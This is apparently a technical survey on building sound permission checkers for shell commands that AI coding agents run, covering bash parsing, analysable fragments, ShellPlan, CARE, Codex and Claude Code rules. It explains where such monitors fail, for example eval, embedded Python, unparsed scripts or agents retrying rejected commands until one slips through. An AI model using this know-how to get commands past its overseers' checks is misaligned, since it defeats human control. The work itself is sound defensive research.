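1. The checker's syntax tree is the one that bash builds, in the version and with the options that will run the command.
2. The shell has the aliases, functions and `PATH` that the checker assumes.
3. Nothing the prediction depends on changes between the check and the run.
4. The checker's description of each program includes everything that program can do.

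The syntax tree needs the longest discussion, so the other three come first here.

A fresh shell in a clean environment satisfies most of the checker's assumptions about aliases, functions and `PATH`. An open session is harder to predict because the shell state has many other parts. Greenberg and Blatt's formal model of the shell includes read-only variables, options, background jobs, the working directory and traps. The checker must know the value of each part unless it makes no difference to the prediction. For example, if an earlier command set a `DEBUG` trap, bash runs the trap's code before `ls docs`, even if `ls` has its usual meaning.

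The gap between check and run matters even for a fixed command such as `rmdir build/old`. If someone replaces `build` with a symbolic link (a file that points to another path) to `docs` after the check, the command removes `docs/old`. Metere says the proof doesn't cover such changes, though a log may reveal them afterwards. The gap is longest when a person has to approve the command, because they may take an hour to answer. One remedy is to include the possible changes in S and allow only commands that are safe whatever the files contain, as in the version of the `rmdir` command with a test.

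Describing by hand what each program does takes a lot of work. *Caruca* (Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues, 2025) automates this. It uses a language model to extract a program's options from its documentation, then runs the program in isolation with many combinations of options and files, and records what it does. For `rm` alone, Caruca generated 8,749,056 combinations. Its descriptions were correct for 59 of 60 commands. The exception was `git`, which needs a repository that Caruca couldn't set up.

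But a sound prediction has to include everything a program could do, even effects that didn't appear in test runs. Caruca tries at most four options at a time by default. This covers 99.998% of the uses that Lamprou and colleagues found in scripts on GitHub, but a permission check also has to handle the rest. Caruca also doesn't vary environment variables, which can change a program's effects. For example, `TMPDIR` can determine where `sort` writes its temporary files. Some programs, such as `xargs`, run whatever command their arguments contain, so no fixed description fits them. A sound checker can instead describe a few programs and options carefully and treat all others as "may do anything".

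A further premise is that the checker's own code is correct. Metere acknowledges that analysers have bugs and proposes naming the tools that a proof relies on and auditing them once. Metere's own soundness argument does not match the published implementation. The argument is about an analyser with a rule for every construct that can produce an effect, but the implementation scans shell scripts for patterns and can miss an `eval` whose name comes from a file.

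### Getting the same tree as bash

A checker can build the wrong parse tree because it assumes the wrong bash options or version, or because its parser has a bug. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) found that the checks in production coding agents did not always parse commands as bash does.

Even a checker that follows the rules of the shell language perfectly can be wrong, because bash itself has bugs. Felici and colleagues tested mksh, another shell, with automatically generated scripts, some valid and some deliberately invalid. They found eight previously unknown bugs, of which mksh's maintainers confirmed seven. Two of these were memory errors that also affected bash. After a memory error, the rules of the language no longer determine what a shell does.

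One way to ensure the agreement is to prove it, which requires a mathematical definition of the shell. Greenberg and Blatt's Smoosh is such a definition for POSIX shell, and they propose using it to prove static analyses sound. Each of its rules defines a single step, in which a command in a given state turns into a remaining command and a new state. For example, if the command after `!` has finished with a nonzero status, the whole command finishes with status 0.

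To prove an analysis sound, one would show for each rule that the prediction before the step includes the step's effects and everything the analysis predicts for the remaining command. By induction, the prediction then covers runs of any length.

Smoosh is also a working shell, so Greenberg and Blatt could test the rules. It passed all 418 tests they used from the official POSIX suite. Bash 4.4 failed four of them in POSIX mode and eight in its default mode. The model therefore follows the standard more closely than bash does, which is a drawback for someone who wants to predict bash. This line has a different result in each:

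```
x=$(cat name.txt) > name.txt
```

The line has no program name, only an assignment and a redirection. Smoosh performs the redirection first, which empties `name.txt`, so `x` is empty too. Bash performs the assignment first, so `x` gets the old contents.

Smoosh also doesn't define how text is parsed into a syntax tree. It uses the parser from a smaller shell, dash, and that parser doesn't support bash's `[[ ]]` tests. A proof based on Smoosh could show that an analysis correctly predicts the effects of running a given tree, but not that bash would build that tree from the text. Proving the latter would require a formal definition of bash's parser, including the effects of aliases and options.

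The other way is to run the checked tree instead of the text. The checker parses the command, works out the argument vectors, and has the harness start the programs with exactly those vectors. Bash never receives the text, so how bash would parse it no longer matters. ShellPlan, which Li presents in the same paper, does this for a restricted part of bash.

This limits the consequences of a parsing mistake. If the checker misses an alias, the result may differ from bash's, but the programs that run are still the ones the classifier approved. However, the harness has to do bash's work itself, including expansions and redirections. Soundness also still depends on the premises about programs and about changes after the check, since `rmdir` interprets its own arguments and reads the disk when it runs.

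### Soundness and measured accuracy

Most developers evaluate a check by testing it on examples. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for a check on agents' shell commands. CARE first rewrites a command in a more standard form and parses it. It then gives separate scores between 0 and 1 to the command's structure, its program and options, its paths, and its matches with 139 known risky patterns. The total is a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.1 for structure and 0.3 for each of the others. CARE allows a command whose total is below 0.15 and denies one whose total is 0.35 or more. For totals in between, it denies the command if there is strong evidence of danger and otherwise asks a language model to decide.

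One of Liu and colleagues' examples uses `rsync` to copy a project's files to another machine. `rsync` scores 0.40 and a pattern for transfers between machines scores 0.75, so the total is 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.345, just below the limit for denial. The language model judged the command safe, and CARE allowed it.

The main test had 220 dangerous commands and 329 safe ones. CARE blocked 167 of the dangerous commands (75.91%) and 3 of the safe ones (0.91%). Its F1 score, which combines the share of dangerous commands blocked with the share of blocked commands that are dangerous, was 85.64%, the highest in the comparison. CARE took 2.32 milliseconds per command on average.

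A sound classifier can have a lower F1 score than an unsound one. A classifier that always asks is sound, but if asking counts as blocking, it would block all 549 commands and get an F1 score of about 57%. CARE scored far higher but is unsound, because it allowed 53 dangerous commands. Even a perfect score on these commands wouldn't establish soundness, which concerns every possible command in every state in S.

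Results can also change with the source of the commands. Liu and colleagues had a language model write 600 commands from descriptions of attacks. Without any check, 74.83% ran successfully in an isolated test environment. With CARE, 52.5% still ran. A version of CARE that blocked all borderline commands instead of sending them to a language model reduced this to 37.33%.

Stricter thresholds don't make CARE a sound classifier. In the version without a language model, lowering the approval threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 raised detection on the main test from 75.91% to 96.82%, but it also raised false positives from 1.82% to 23.10%. Lowering it to 0.05 caused more false positives and caught no more dangerous commands.

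Liu and colleagues don't claim that CARE is sound. They describe it as partial risk reduction, and the aim of its rewriting step as "bounded normalization, not full semantic recovery". They estimate that if 1% of an agent's commands were dangerous, then in every 10,000 commands CARE would miss 24 of the 100 dangerous ones and block about 90 harmless ones.

CARE also treats missing information differently from a sound classifier. If a command doesn't parse, CARE denies it outright only if it also contains high-risk words. Otherwise, CARE scores it. A program that isn't in CARE's list gets a score of 0.35, which adds only 0.105 to the total, so CARE allows it if nothing else looks risky. A sound classifier would have to assume that both the unparsed text and the unknown program may do anything, and ask the user.

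## Which parts of bash can be analysed soundly

A classifier that prompts the user about everything it can't predict is only practical if it can predict much of what agents write. One can build up the predictable part of bash in steps. Each step admits more constructs, giving a larger fragment of bash, but also adds assumptions that must hold for the classifier to stay sound. All the steps assume a fresh shell in a clean environment.

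### Step 1: plain words and four operators

The smallest useful fragment has this grammar:

```
script    =  command, then any number of: operator command
operator  =  &&   or   ||   or   ;   or   |
command   =  one or more words
word      =  letters, digits and the characters . / _ -
```

The first word of a command must not be a keyword such as `if` or `time`. Nothing in these words can expand, so the argument vectors are already in the text. The line `ls docs && wc -l notes.txt | sort` contains three:

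```
["ls", "docs"]
["wc", "-l", "notes.txt"]
["sort"]
```

If `ls` fails, bash doesn't run the other two, but it can't run any command that isn't on this list. Let D(v) be everything that a program could do when it starts with the argument vector v, whatever its input and whatever the files on the disk contain. The checker predicts all of these effects together:

```
Predicted(c)  =  D(v1) ∪ D(v2) ∪ ... ∪ D(vn)
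```

The symbol ∪ joins two sets into one. This prediction covers every run, because each run uses only vectors on the list.

The grammar alone isn't enough, since `eval ls` and `source settings.sh` also consist of plain words. The checker also has to predict "may do anything" for every built-in command that runs text as code or changes the shell state. These commands include `alias` and `shopt`, and also `cd` unless the checker tracks the working directory. This rule ensures that no approved command can change how bash parses a later line, so a line break is as safe as a semicolon.

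OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, analyses a restricted fragment of bash. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, Codex splits a script into separate commands only if it consists of plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. It does not split a script that contains a variable, an assignment, a wildcard, a redirection, a substitution or control flow. After splitting a script, Codex checks each command and its arguments against the user's rules and applies the strictest result to the whole script. For example, if the rules allow `git add` but require a prompt for `make`, Codex prompts for `git add . && make`.

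These rules match the beginning of an argument vector, so a rule that allows `git add` covers every argument that could follow. The rule is sound only if the policy permits the effects of all those arguments. OpenAI's example also starts bash with `-lc`. The `l`, like `--login`, makes bash read the user's profile files first, so the meaning of `git` also depends on those files.

GitHub's *Bash Command Parser Specification* gives similar splitting rules. Its rules also split commands at line breaks, unless a backslash at the end of the line continues the command.

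### Step 2: quotes, redirections, branches and loops

The next fragment adds quoted text, redirections to literal paths, and control flow:

```
word         =  as before, or quoted text without $, backquotes or backslashes
redirection  =  < word   or   > word   or   >> word   or   a here-document
command      =  as before, with any redirections, or one of
                if script; then script; else script; fi
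                while script; do script; done
```

Quoted text is simple to handle because bash only removes the quotes. A redirection to a literal path adds one effect, reading or writing that path, assuming that the checker has the right working directory and the path isn't a link.

A here-document is a block of text inside the script that a command receives as its input:

```
cat << 'EOF' > notes.txt
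Apples cost $5
EOF
```

This command writes one line to `notes.txt`. Because the end marker `EOF` is quoted, bash doesn't change the text. Without the quotes, bash would replace `$5` with the script's fifth argument and run any command substitution in the text. Step 2 therefore accepts only here-documents with a quoted marker.

Agents often write files with redirections. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) counted 153,496 agent commands that did more than inspect something. Of these, 29.2% wrote a file with `cat` and a here-document, and another 4.5% wrote one with `echo`. A fragment of bash without redirections excludes all of these writes. *FACET* (2026) also points out that `cat` can either read a file or create one, so a checker can't classify the command by its name.

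For branches and loops, the checker can assume that every condition and every body runs, so the prediction is still the union of D over all the commands in the text. Because the prediction is a set, it doesn't depend on how many times a loop runs, whether the loop ends, or the order of the effects. This also assumes that D holds whatever the earlier commands did to the files.

Ignoring tests makes some predictions too broad. The example script in the previous section removes a directory only after a test confirms that its name is `build`. A checker that ignores tests predicts that the script may remove any empty directory, so it prompts the user for confirmation.

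A more precise checker would follow each branch separately and track what the test implies there. SaSh, the bug finder by Lazarek and colleagues, does this, which takes more time. On 119 correct scripts from a benchmark suite, it finished 77 within a second and 110 within a minute, but three were still running after an hour. SaSh also follows most loops for only three rounds by default, so a permission check that did the same could miss something that happens only in the fourth round.

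### Step 3: known variables and substitutions in arguments

This step admits assignments and two kinds of expansion:

```
assignment  =  name=word
word        =  as before, or "$name", or "$(script)"
```

The checker keeps a table of variables with known values and replaces each use of those variables with its value. It can also handle a `for` loop over literal words, such as `for f in docs src; do ls "$f"; done`, by analysing the body once for each word.

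Loops make variables harder to track:

```
dir=docs
while read -r line; do
    ls "$dir"
    dir=$line
done < list.txt
```

The loop's first iteration lists `docs`, and the second lists whatever directory is named on the first line of `list.txt`. A checker that reads the script once from top to bottom would wrongly predict only `ls docs`. To avoid this error, a checker has to mark every variable that the loop may change as unknown before it analyses the loop body.

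Some assignments have to stay outside the fragment. Assigning to a variable that bash itself uses, such as `PATH`, `IFS` or `POSIXLY_CORRECT`, can change how later lines work. Array subscripts are also a problem, because bash treats the text in the brackets as arithmetic or as a plain string, depending on the kind of array. If the checker doesn't know the kind, it can still safely admit a plain number, as in `a[3]=x`. According to *Parsing Bash is Undecidable*, bash then stores the value under the number 3 or the string "3", and neither interpretation has a side effect.

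When a command substitution appears inside a quoted argument, the checker analyses the commands in the parentheses like any other script and treats their output as unknown text. The innermost substitution contains no others, so the earlier rules make its prediction sound. The command around it receives one argument containing unknown text, so the prediction for that command is sound if D covers every text that could appear there. The same reasoning applies to each level further out.

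D can be very large for an unknown argument, because the text might be an option or the path of any file. The checker can sometimes narrow it down. Metere replaces an unknown path with a regular expression that matches every value it could have. In *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again*, their 2025 workshop paper on static analysis for shell programs, Lazarek and colleagues propose doing this for the output of whole pipelines. Each program gets a type that describes the lines it reads and writes. For example, `grep '^desc'` accepts any lines and outputs only lines that begin with `desc`. Applied to a permission check, this helps with a command such as:

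```
wc -l "$(ls | grep '^doc' | head -n 1)"
```

`grep` outputs only lines that begin with `doc`, and `head` passes on the first of them unchanged. The argument of `wc` is therefore either empty or begins with `doc`, so it can't be an option. This conclusion also assumes that the checker's description of each program's output is right.

### Step 4: aliases, functions and sourced files

Morbig, a static parser by Jeannerod and colleagues, can handle aliases. It splits the text into words, operators and line breaks, then determines each word's role. It first treats a word such as `for` as a keyword. If that causes a syntax error, it returns to a saved parser state and treats `for` as an ordinary word. This lets Morbig use the POSIX grammar rules exactly as printed, with only about 250 lines of extra code for the shell's peculiarities. Jeannerod and colleagues counted about 5,000 such lines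 in bash, though bash also implements a much larger language. Morbig parses a script in 12 milliseconds on average.

Morbig carries out `alias` commands only at the top level and, according to its Debian manual page, *MORBIG(1)*, treats `unalias` the same way. This works because bash reaches every top-level command unless the script stops first, so the parser can update its own list of aliases at the same point.

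This rule must be stricter for a sound check of bash. The text of the alias has to be literal, and the `alias` command can't be part of a list such as `test -f notes && alias say=echo`. The checker also has to determine whether `expand_aliases` is on and when bash makes each alias take effect. A cautious checker can require all aliases to come at the start of the script, before any functions or substitutions, so that the same aliases apply to everything after them.

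Functions need less care with timing if their definitions are in the same text. The checker can inline each call, or it can analyse the body once, treating all the function's arguments as unknown. The second method is less precise, but it also works for recursive functions, because the prediction for the body covers every call, however deep. With either method, the checker has to assume that the definition takes effect, which it does in a fresh shell.

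The checker can treat a sourced file as part of the script if the file doesn't change before bash reads it. The harness can make sure of that by keeping the file where neither the agent nor any program it starts can write.

### What each construct requires

| Construct | Step | Assumption it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain words with and, or, semicolon or pipe | 1 | Names have their usual meanings, and D is complete for each program |
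| Quoted text | 2 | The checker and bash agree on where the quotes end |
| Redirection to a literal path | 2 | The path leads to the expected file |
| Branches and loops, with every body counted | 2 | D holds whatever earlier commands did |
| Variables with known values | 3 | The checker notices every possible change |
| Command substitution in a quoted argument | 3 | D covers any text in that position |
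| Top-level aliases with literal text | 4 | The checker applies them when bash does |
| Functions defined in the same text | 4 | The definition takes effect |
| Sourced files | 4 | The file doesn't change before bash reads it |
| `eval` on constant text | 4 | The checker parses the text in the shell state at that point |
| `eval` on unknown text | outside | |
| Command names that the checker can't compute | outside | |

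The last two constructs are outside the subset because the checker can predict only that they may do anything. Step 3 could include a filename pattern such as `*.txt`, treated as an unknown number of unknown arguments, if D covers those as well.

SaSh similarly handles `eval` and sourced files only when the whole argument is known, and it ignores `trap`. But when SaSh has no description of a program, it treats the program as having no effects, whereas a sound classifier has to allow that the program could have effects.

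This script has lines from every step:

```
 1  shopt -s expand_aliases; alias count='wc -l'
 2  ls docs && echo found
 3  echo 'Line counts' > report.txt
 4  if test -f notes.txt; then cat notes.txt; fi
 5  dir=docs
 6  ls "$dir"
 7  echo "Today is $(date)"
 8  for f in notes.txt report.txt; do count "$f"; done
 9  eval "$(cat extra.txt)"
10  ls docs
```

A line belongs to the highest step that any of its constructs needs:

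| Line | Step | What the checker predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | No program runs; from line 2 on, `count` means `wc -l` |
| 2 | 1 | `ls docs` and `echo found` |
| 3 | 2 | `echo`, and a write to `report.txt` |
| 4 | 2 | `test -f notes.txt` and `cat notes.txt` |
| 5 | 3 | No program runs; `dir` is `docs` |
| 6 | 3 | `ls docs` |
| 7 | 3 | `date`, and `echo` with text that begins with `Today is` |
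| 8 | 4 | `wc -l notes.txt` and `wc -l report.txt` |
| 9 | outside | `cat extra.txt`, then anything |
| 10 | outside | Anything, because line 9 may have redefined `ls` |

Lines 2 and 10 have the same first command, but only line 2 is predictable. The whole script is harmless if `extra.txt` contains only `echo done`, but the classifier still has to ask for approval because the file could contain something else when bash reaches line 9. If line 9 were removed, the classifier could approve the other nine lines under a policy that permits reading the project and writing `report.txt`.

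### ShellPlan

ShellPlan, which Li presented in November 2026, is a fragment with a complete design and its own program for running commands. It turns the text into a plan, a data structure with this grammar:

```
plan     =  command, or two plans joined by ; or && or || or |
command  =  assignments, program word, other words, redirections
```

The program word must be literal. The other words may contain literal text, variables, filename patterns and command substitutions, each of which holds a smaller plan. There are no branches, loops, aliases or functions, so ShellPlan leaves out much of steps 2 and 4. But it goes beyond step 3 in one respect, because it doesn't need to know the value of a variable in advance. It works as follows:

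1. ShellPlan compiles the text into a plan. If the text contains anything outside the grammar, it escalates the command, which means that it withholds approval, and gives a reason.
2. It checks every command in the plan, including those inside substitutions. The policy must permit the program, the program must not be an interpreter such as `python`, and the arguments and redirections must have an approved form. Assignments may only set variables for language, time zone and display.
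3. It starts to carry out the plan. When it reaches a command, it expands the words and checks the finished argument vector again. It also makes sure that the program file is outside the workspace, the project directory where the agent works.
4. It starts the program with `execve`, the operating system call that runs a program file with a given argument vector. No shell is involved.

The check after expansion matters in a command like `uniq $(cat list.txt)`. The program `uniq` removes repeated lines from a file, but if it gets two filenames, it writes its output to the second, so ShellPlan's description of `uniq` permits only one. The command's text doesn't show how many names `list.txt` contains. If it contains one, the check can pass. If it contains two, ShellPlan stops before it starts `uniq` but after it has run `cat`, so a plan can stop with only some of its commands run.

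*Practically Correct, Just-in-Time Shell Script Parallelization*, by Kallas, Mustafa and colleagues, describes PaSh-JIT, a tool that speeds up scripts by running parts of them in parallel. It alternates between running a script and analysing it, because expansions often depend on the current state of the shell and the files.

Li proves two theorems about ShellPlan. Under the theorem on single interpretation, if ShellPlan rejects a command before running it, it starts none of the command's programs and opens none of its redirection targets. At most it runs a few fixed, read-only probes, such as a query for a Git repository's settings. If ShellPlan accepts the plan, every process it starts directly is either such a probe or a command that passed all the checks, and it never gives any of the text to a shell. The proof is by induction on the height of the plan, since the plan inside a substitution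 is always smaller than the one around it. It requires no assumptions about what the programs do once they are running.

The theorem on effect containment does require some:

- The environment variables, the user's configuration and the programs outside the workspace are trustworthy. An attacker controls only files in the workspace and text that the agent reads.
- Each program interprets its options as its description says, and with approved arguments it writes no files of its own. The exceptions are temporary files from `sort` and an index file that some `git` commands refresh.
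- Every program in the plan is one that ShellPlan has a description for. There are 20 such core utilities, including `find` and `git`. For `git`, the description covers only six read-only subcommands.

Under these assumptions, every process that results from the plan is a checked command, a probe, or a helper that the trusted configuration calls for. Every file that the checked commands write is an approved redirection target or one of the two exceptions. The theorem doesn't limit which files the programs read. If a user's policy permits a program without a description, such as `make`, only single interpretation still holds, because ShellPlan controls how the program starts but not what it does.

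Neither theorem says that a command has the same result as in bash. Li found a case where it doesn't:

```
echo "hello world" | echo test=$(cat)
```

Bash prints `test=hello world` because the `cat` inside the substitution inherits the input of the command around it, and so reads from the pipe. ShellPlan prints only `test=` because it gives commands in a substitution an empty input. The difference does no harm by itself, and both theorems hold, since only `echo` and `cat` run and no file changes. But an agent that relies on the output gets a wrong answer without an error message. A replacement shell has to reproduce many small rules like this one, and missing any of them can cause a similar mistake.

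### Debian's installation scripts

How large these fragments are in practice depends on what people and agents write. The most detailed count of shell constructs is fairly old. Jeannerod and colleagues collected all 31,832 scripts in Debian's unstable distribution, as of 29 November 2016, that run when someone installs, upgrades or removes a package. They left out 296 bash scripts, 14 Perl scripts and one compiled program, leaving 31,521 POSIX shell scripts. Morbig parsed 31,484 of them, or 99.88%.

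| Construct | Uses | Scripts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `alias` | 2 | 2 |
| `eval` | 42 | 30 |
| `trap` | 32 | 28 |
| `.` (the POSIX form of `source`) | 4,922 | 2,900 |
| Function definitions | 3,455 | 1,500 |
| `for` loops | 3,564 | 2,400 |
| `if` | 56,643 | 27,122 |

The constructs that make parsing undecidable are rare in these scripts. `alias` appears twice, both times at the top level, and about one script in a thousand uses `eval`. Sourced files are a much bigger concern, since 9% of the scripts source at least one. Only one of the functions is recursive. Four scripts define the same function differently in the two branches of an `if`, as in the earlier `show` example.

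A tool can also determine many values before a script runs. Of the 3,564 `for` loops, 1,147 go through a list that contains variables, 213 a list with a command substitution, and 126 a list with a filename pattern. Jeannerod and colleagues conclude that a tool could replace at least 59% of the loops with copies of their bodies (their counts give 58%). They also found that 1,295 of 2,841 variables were constants, meaning that a script assigns them only once and at the top level (this is 46%, although the paper prints 33%). They call this analysis too simple, and a sound checker would need more because a script can use a variable before assigning it.

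Describing the programs that scripts call may take more work than handling the syntax. Jeannerod and colleagues found that 5.7% of the scripts use at least one command that appears in ten scripts or fewer, and 25.7% use at least one that appears in 500 or fewer. A checker that described only the commands appearing in more than 500 scripts could not analyse about a quarter of the corpus.

These numbers probably make shell code look more regular than it is. The study excluded bash scripts, which could contain arrays, `extglob` and other features that only bash has. Packaging scripts also resemble each other. Jeannerod and colleagues cite an earlier project in which 52 templates fully covered 64.3% of the 25,440 scripts in an older Debian release. Maintainers write these scripts for a narrow purpose and follow rules about how they should behave, so the scripts are a poor sample of what an agent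 sends to a shell.

### Commands that agents write

Newer studies count agents' own commands, though in less detail. Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, gave two models office and programming tasks from two benchmarks. TheAgentCompany simulates a software company, and APEX-Agents has tasks from banking, consulting and law. When bash was the only tool, the models' calls contained these constructs:

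| Benchmark and model | Pipe | And/or | Branch or loop | Here-document | Several lines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | 56.4% | 51.6% | 23.6% | 9.9% | 51.1% |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | 51.8% | 50.3% | 31.5% | 33.3% | 49.8% |
| APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | 32.5% | 48.6% | 58.3% | 16.8% | 67.1% |
| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 11.6% | 77.3% | 82.7% | 83.8% |

Pipes and and/or lists are common, so splitting at operators is worthwhile. But step 1 does not cover between a tenth and four fifths of the calls because of here-documents alone. The figures for branches and loops are harder to interpret because Mak and colleagues searched the whole text of each call, including programs in other languages, so a `for` in a Python program counts as a loop. On APEX-Agents, most of the matches for branches and loops disappeared when they removed embedded programs and quoted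 text.

The embedded programs are a greater obstacle than bash's own syntax. Consider a call of this form:

```
python3 - << 'EOF'
print("hello")
EOF
```

For bash, this is one simple command with a here-document, well within step 2. But Python can do anything the user's account can do, so without analysing the Python code the checker has to predict "may do anything", as it does for `eval` on unknown text. Of the 153,496 agent commands above, 21.2% started Python. *FACET* examined 39,136 commands from successful runs on terminal tasks, and three programs, `cat`, `python3` and `ls`, made up 69.5% of them. A checker could describe `ls` and `cat` once and reuse those descriptions for a large share of the commands. A fixed description of `python3` wouldn't help, because what it does depends on the program it receives.

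## What to do with commands outside the analysable part

A checker still has to give an answer when a command contains a Python program in a here-document or an `eval` of a file's contents. Because it cannot analyse these commands, it must always predict that they may do anything, rather than treat them as harmless.

Code can easily break this rule by accident. Take this Python fragment from an imaginary checker:

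```
commands = parse(text)        # an empty list if parsing fails
if all(permitted(c) for c in commands):
    answer = "allow"
```

In Python, `all` returns true for an empty list, because the list contains nothing that fails the test. The checker therefore approves every script it can't parse. A timeout, a crash or a limit on input length can cause the same mistake.

A setting can also break the rule. In the code editor Zed, users write text patterns for commands to allow, deny or confirm. According to Zed's *Tool Permissions*, the editor asks for confirmation when no pattern matches, but users can change this fallback to "allow", which lets commands that match no pattern run without confirmation.

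Most commands that defeat the analysis are probably harmless, so refusing them all would be a waste. There are several other responses:

| Response | What it guarantees | Main cost | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask a person | No automatic approval | Interruptions | Whether the person notices a problem |
| Treat the script as one opaque command | Rules for single programs can't approve it | More questions | Deny rules for single programs don't match either |
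| Return it to the agent with a reason | Only commands that pass the check run | Extra turns, some unfinished tasks | Commands with no analysable equivalent |
| Ask a second model | Nothing strict | Seconds and tokens | Mistakes at a rate one can only estimate |
| Check during execution | The check has the actual values | A modified shell | What earlier commands have already done |
| Run it in a sandbox | No effects beyond the limits | Setup, blocked network access | Unwanted changes within the limits |

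### Asking a person

In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user when a command's text doesn't show what it will do. Anthropic documents that it asks when it can't fully parse a command. It always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters, which its analysis doesn't parse. It also asks if a command sets, unsets or loops over a special variable such as `PATH` or `IFS`, even when the rest of the command only reads files. It accepts an unquoted filename pattern after `ls` or `wc`, but not after `find` or `sort`, because the pattern could expand to an option that writes files or runs programs.

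Claude Code approves a compound command only if every part qualifies, but a deny or ask rule applies if any part matches, including a part inside a command substitution or a loop body. For example, an ask rule for `make` still triggers a prompt for `echo "$(make)"`. Claude Code treats an unfinished line such as `npm test &&` as unparseable, so a rule that allows `npm` commands doesn't approve it.

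Such rules are still not a security boundary. For example, a rule against reading a file covers `cat` but not a Python script that opens the file.

A user asked to approve `eval "$(cat extra.txt)"` sees the same characters that the checker couldn't analyse, but can open `extra.txt` and may know who wrote it and why the agent needs it. The user can also accept a risk, which a checker can't do because it only compares commands with a fixed policy. Approving the command makes a one-time exception to that policy.

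A good prompt makes this easier by pointing to the part that stopped the analysis. For long scripts, a bug finder could help. SaSh, by Lazarek and colleagues, took 4.8 seconds to find a destructive bug in a 450-line updater script. Its warning gave the user specific things to check: the line, the files at risk and the variable that could be empty. SaSh makes optimistic assumptions, so a script that produces no warning may still have bugs.

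None of this helps if users approve prompts without reading them, and the evidence on that is discouraging. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That alone doesn't show carelessness, since most prompts probably concern safe commands. In a more informative experiment from the same article, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, once in each session, replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it ran nothing dangerous.) Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

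The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than people with something to lose. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing these prompts as the default. Even so, the rate is so low that I wouldn't be reassured if it were three times as high.

Even if it tripled, people would still approve most of the dangerous commands. They would probably do worse with an opaque `eval`, because the dangerous commands in the experiment were visible.

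Frequent prompts also lead users to approve commands in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand, and many of these rules let an interpreter such as `python` run with any arguments. Under such a rule, a command that the checker classifies as "may do anything" runs without a prompt. A checker that shows fewer needless prompts is therefore probably safer in practice, even if its formal guarantee is the same.

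### Treating the script as one command

Codex splits only scripts made of plain words and a few operators. If a script contains anything more, such as a redirection or a variable, OpenAI says that Codex treats the whole script as a single invocation of bash and compares the user's rules with this list:

```
["bash", "-lc", "<full script>"]
```

A rule that allows `ls` doesn't match `ls docs > list.txt`, because the list checked against the rules begins with `bash`. This is safe, since a rule for one program can't approve a script that may run others. But a rule that forbids a program fails to match for the same reason, so a rule against `make` covers `make test` but not `make test > log.txt`. The rules don't approve the second command either, so what happens to it depends on how the harness handles scripts that no rule matches.

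Users can also write rules for the opaque form. A rule that includes the full script approves little beyond that script, but one with only `bash` and `-lc` as its prefix would approve every script that Codex doesn't split.

Claude Code's handling of nested commands keeps deny rules more useful. A checker can search the parts of a script it managed to parse for forbidden commands, and still treat the whole script as unanalysable when deciding whether to approve it.

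Treating unanalysable commands as opaque holds back many ordinary commands. Li tested several checks on 161 commands that only read files, and Codex's check did not approve 37 of them (23%).

### Returning the command to the agent

ShellPlan withheld approval from 12 of the same 161 commands (7.5%), and it allowed none of 316 other commands that did more than read. When it withholds approval, it gives a reason, which the agent can use to write the command differently. Li gives two harmless commands that ShellPlan rejects:

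```
cd src && grep -rn 'def' .      # cd is an unsupported built-in
nl -ba src/app.py               # nl isn't on the list of programs
```

An agent could replace them with these:

```
grep -rn 'def' src
cat -n src/app.py
```

The output is nearly the same, and ShellPlan has descriptions of both `grep` and `cat`.

To measure the cost, Li gave ten models ten benign tasks each. Six were standard development tasks. The other four asked for shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support, such as brace expansion. No person was available to approve anything, so an agent whose command ShellPlan withheld had to rewrite it or use a separate tool for reading files. The models finished this many tasks:

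| Models | Kind of task | Without a check | With ShellPlan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six frontier models | standard | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
| Six frontier models | unsupported syntax | 24 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Four smaller models | standard | 17 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Four smaller models | unsupported syntax | 16 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| All ten | all | 93 of 100 | 74 of 100 |

The smaller models account for 15 of the 19 lost tasks. ShellPlan withheld at least one command in 54 of the benign runs, and the agents still finished 36 of these, including 27 where they rewrote a shell command. The harm from refusing a command therefore depends heavily on how well the agent can recover, and for frontier models it was small. The benchmark has only ten different tasks, though, so it provides little evidence about unusual work.

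Li also tested ShellPlan on recorded commands from real agent sessions. In one set, from a software repair benchmark, it allowed 343 of 456 read-only steps. In another it allowed none of 108, because every command began with `cd`. Across both sets, `cd` and `nl` caused 198 of the 221 refusals. Tracking the working directory and adding a description of `nl` would probably remove most of them. The agents in these recordings had no chance to respond to a refusal, so the figures measure the check's coverage, not how many tasks it would prevent.

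An agent may keep trying variants of a rejected command until one passes. This does no harm if the check is sound, because the policy permits any command that passes. With an unsound check, each retry is another chance for a forbidden command to pass by mistake, so the harness should limit the number of attempts.

### Asking a second model

A language model can read a command that a parser can't handle and estimate what it will do. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model makes this estimate instead of the user. Anthropic made auto mode the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions, so the prompts described above now appear mainly for users who choose manual mode.

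Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the second stage reviews the same input, reasoning before it answers. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. Adding the second stage also let more bad actions through, raising the share allowed from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

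When the model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user. If no user is available, it ends the process.

A second model takes time and uses tokens. In Li's benchmark, a remote model that judged each command added a median of about 6 seconds per task, compared with 1.28 milliseconds for ShellPlan. The agents finished 87 of the 100 benign tasks with this judge, more than with ShellPlan.

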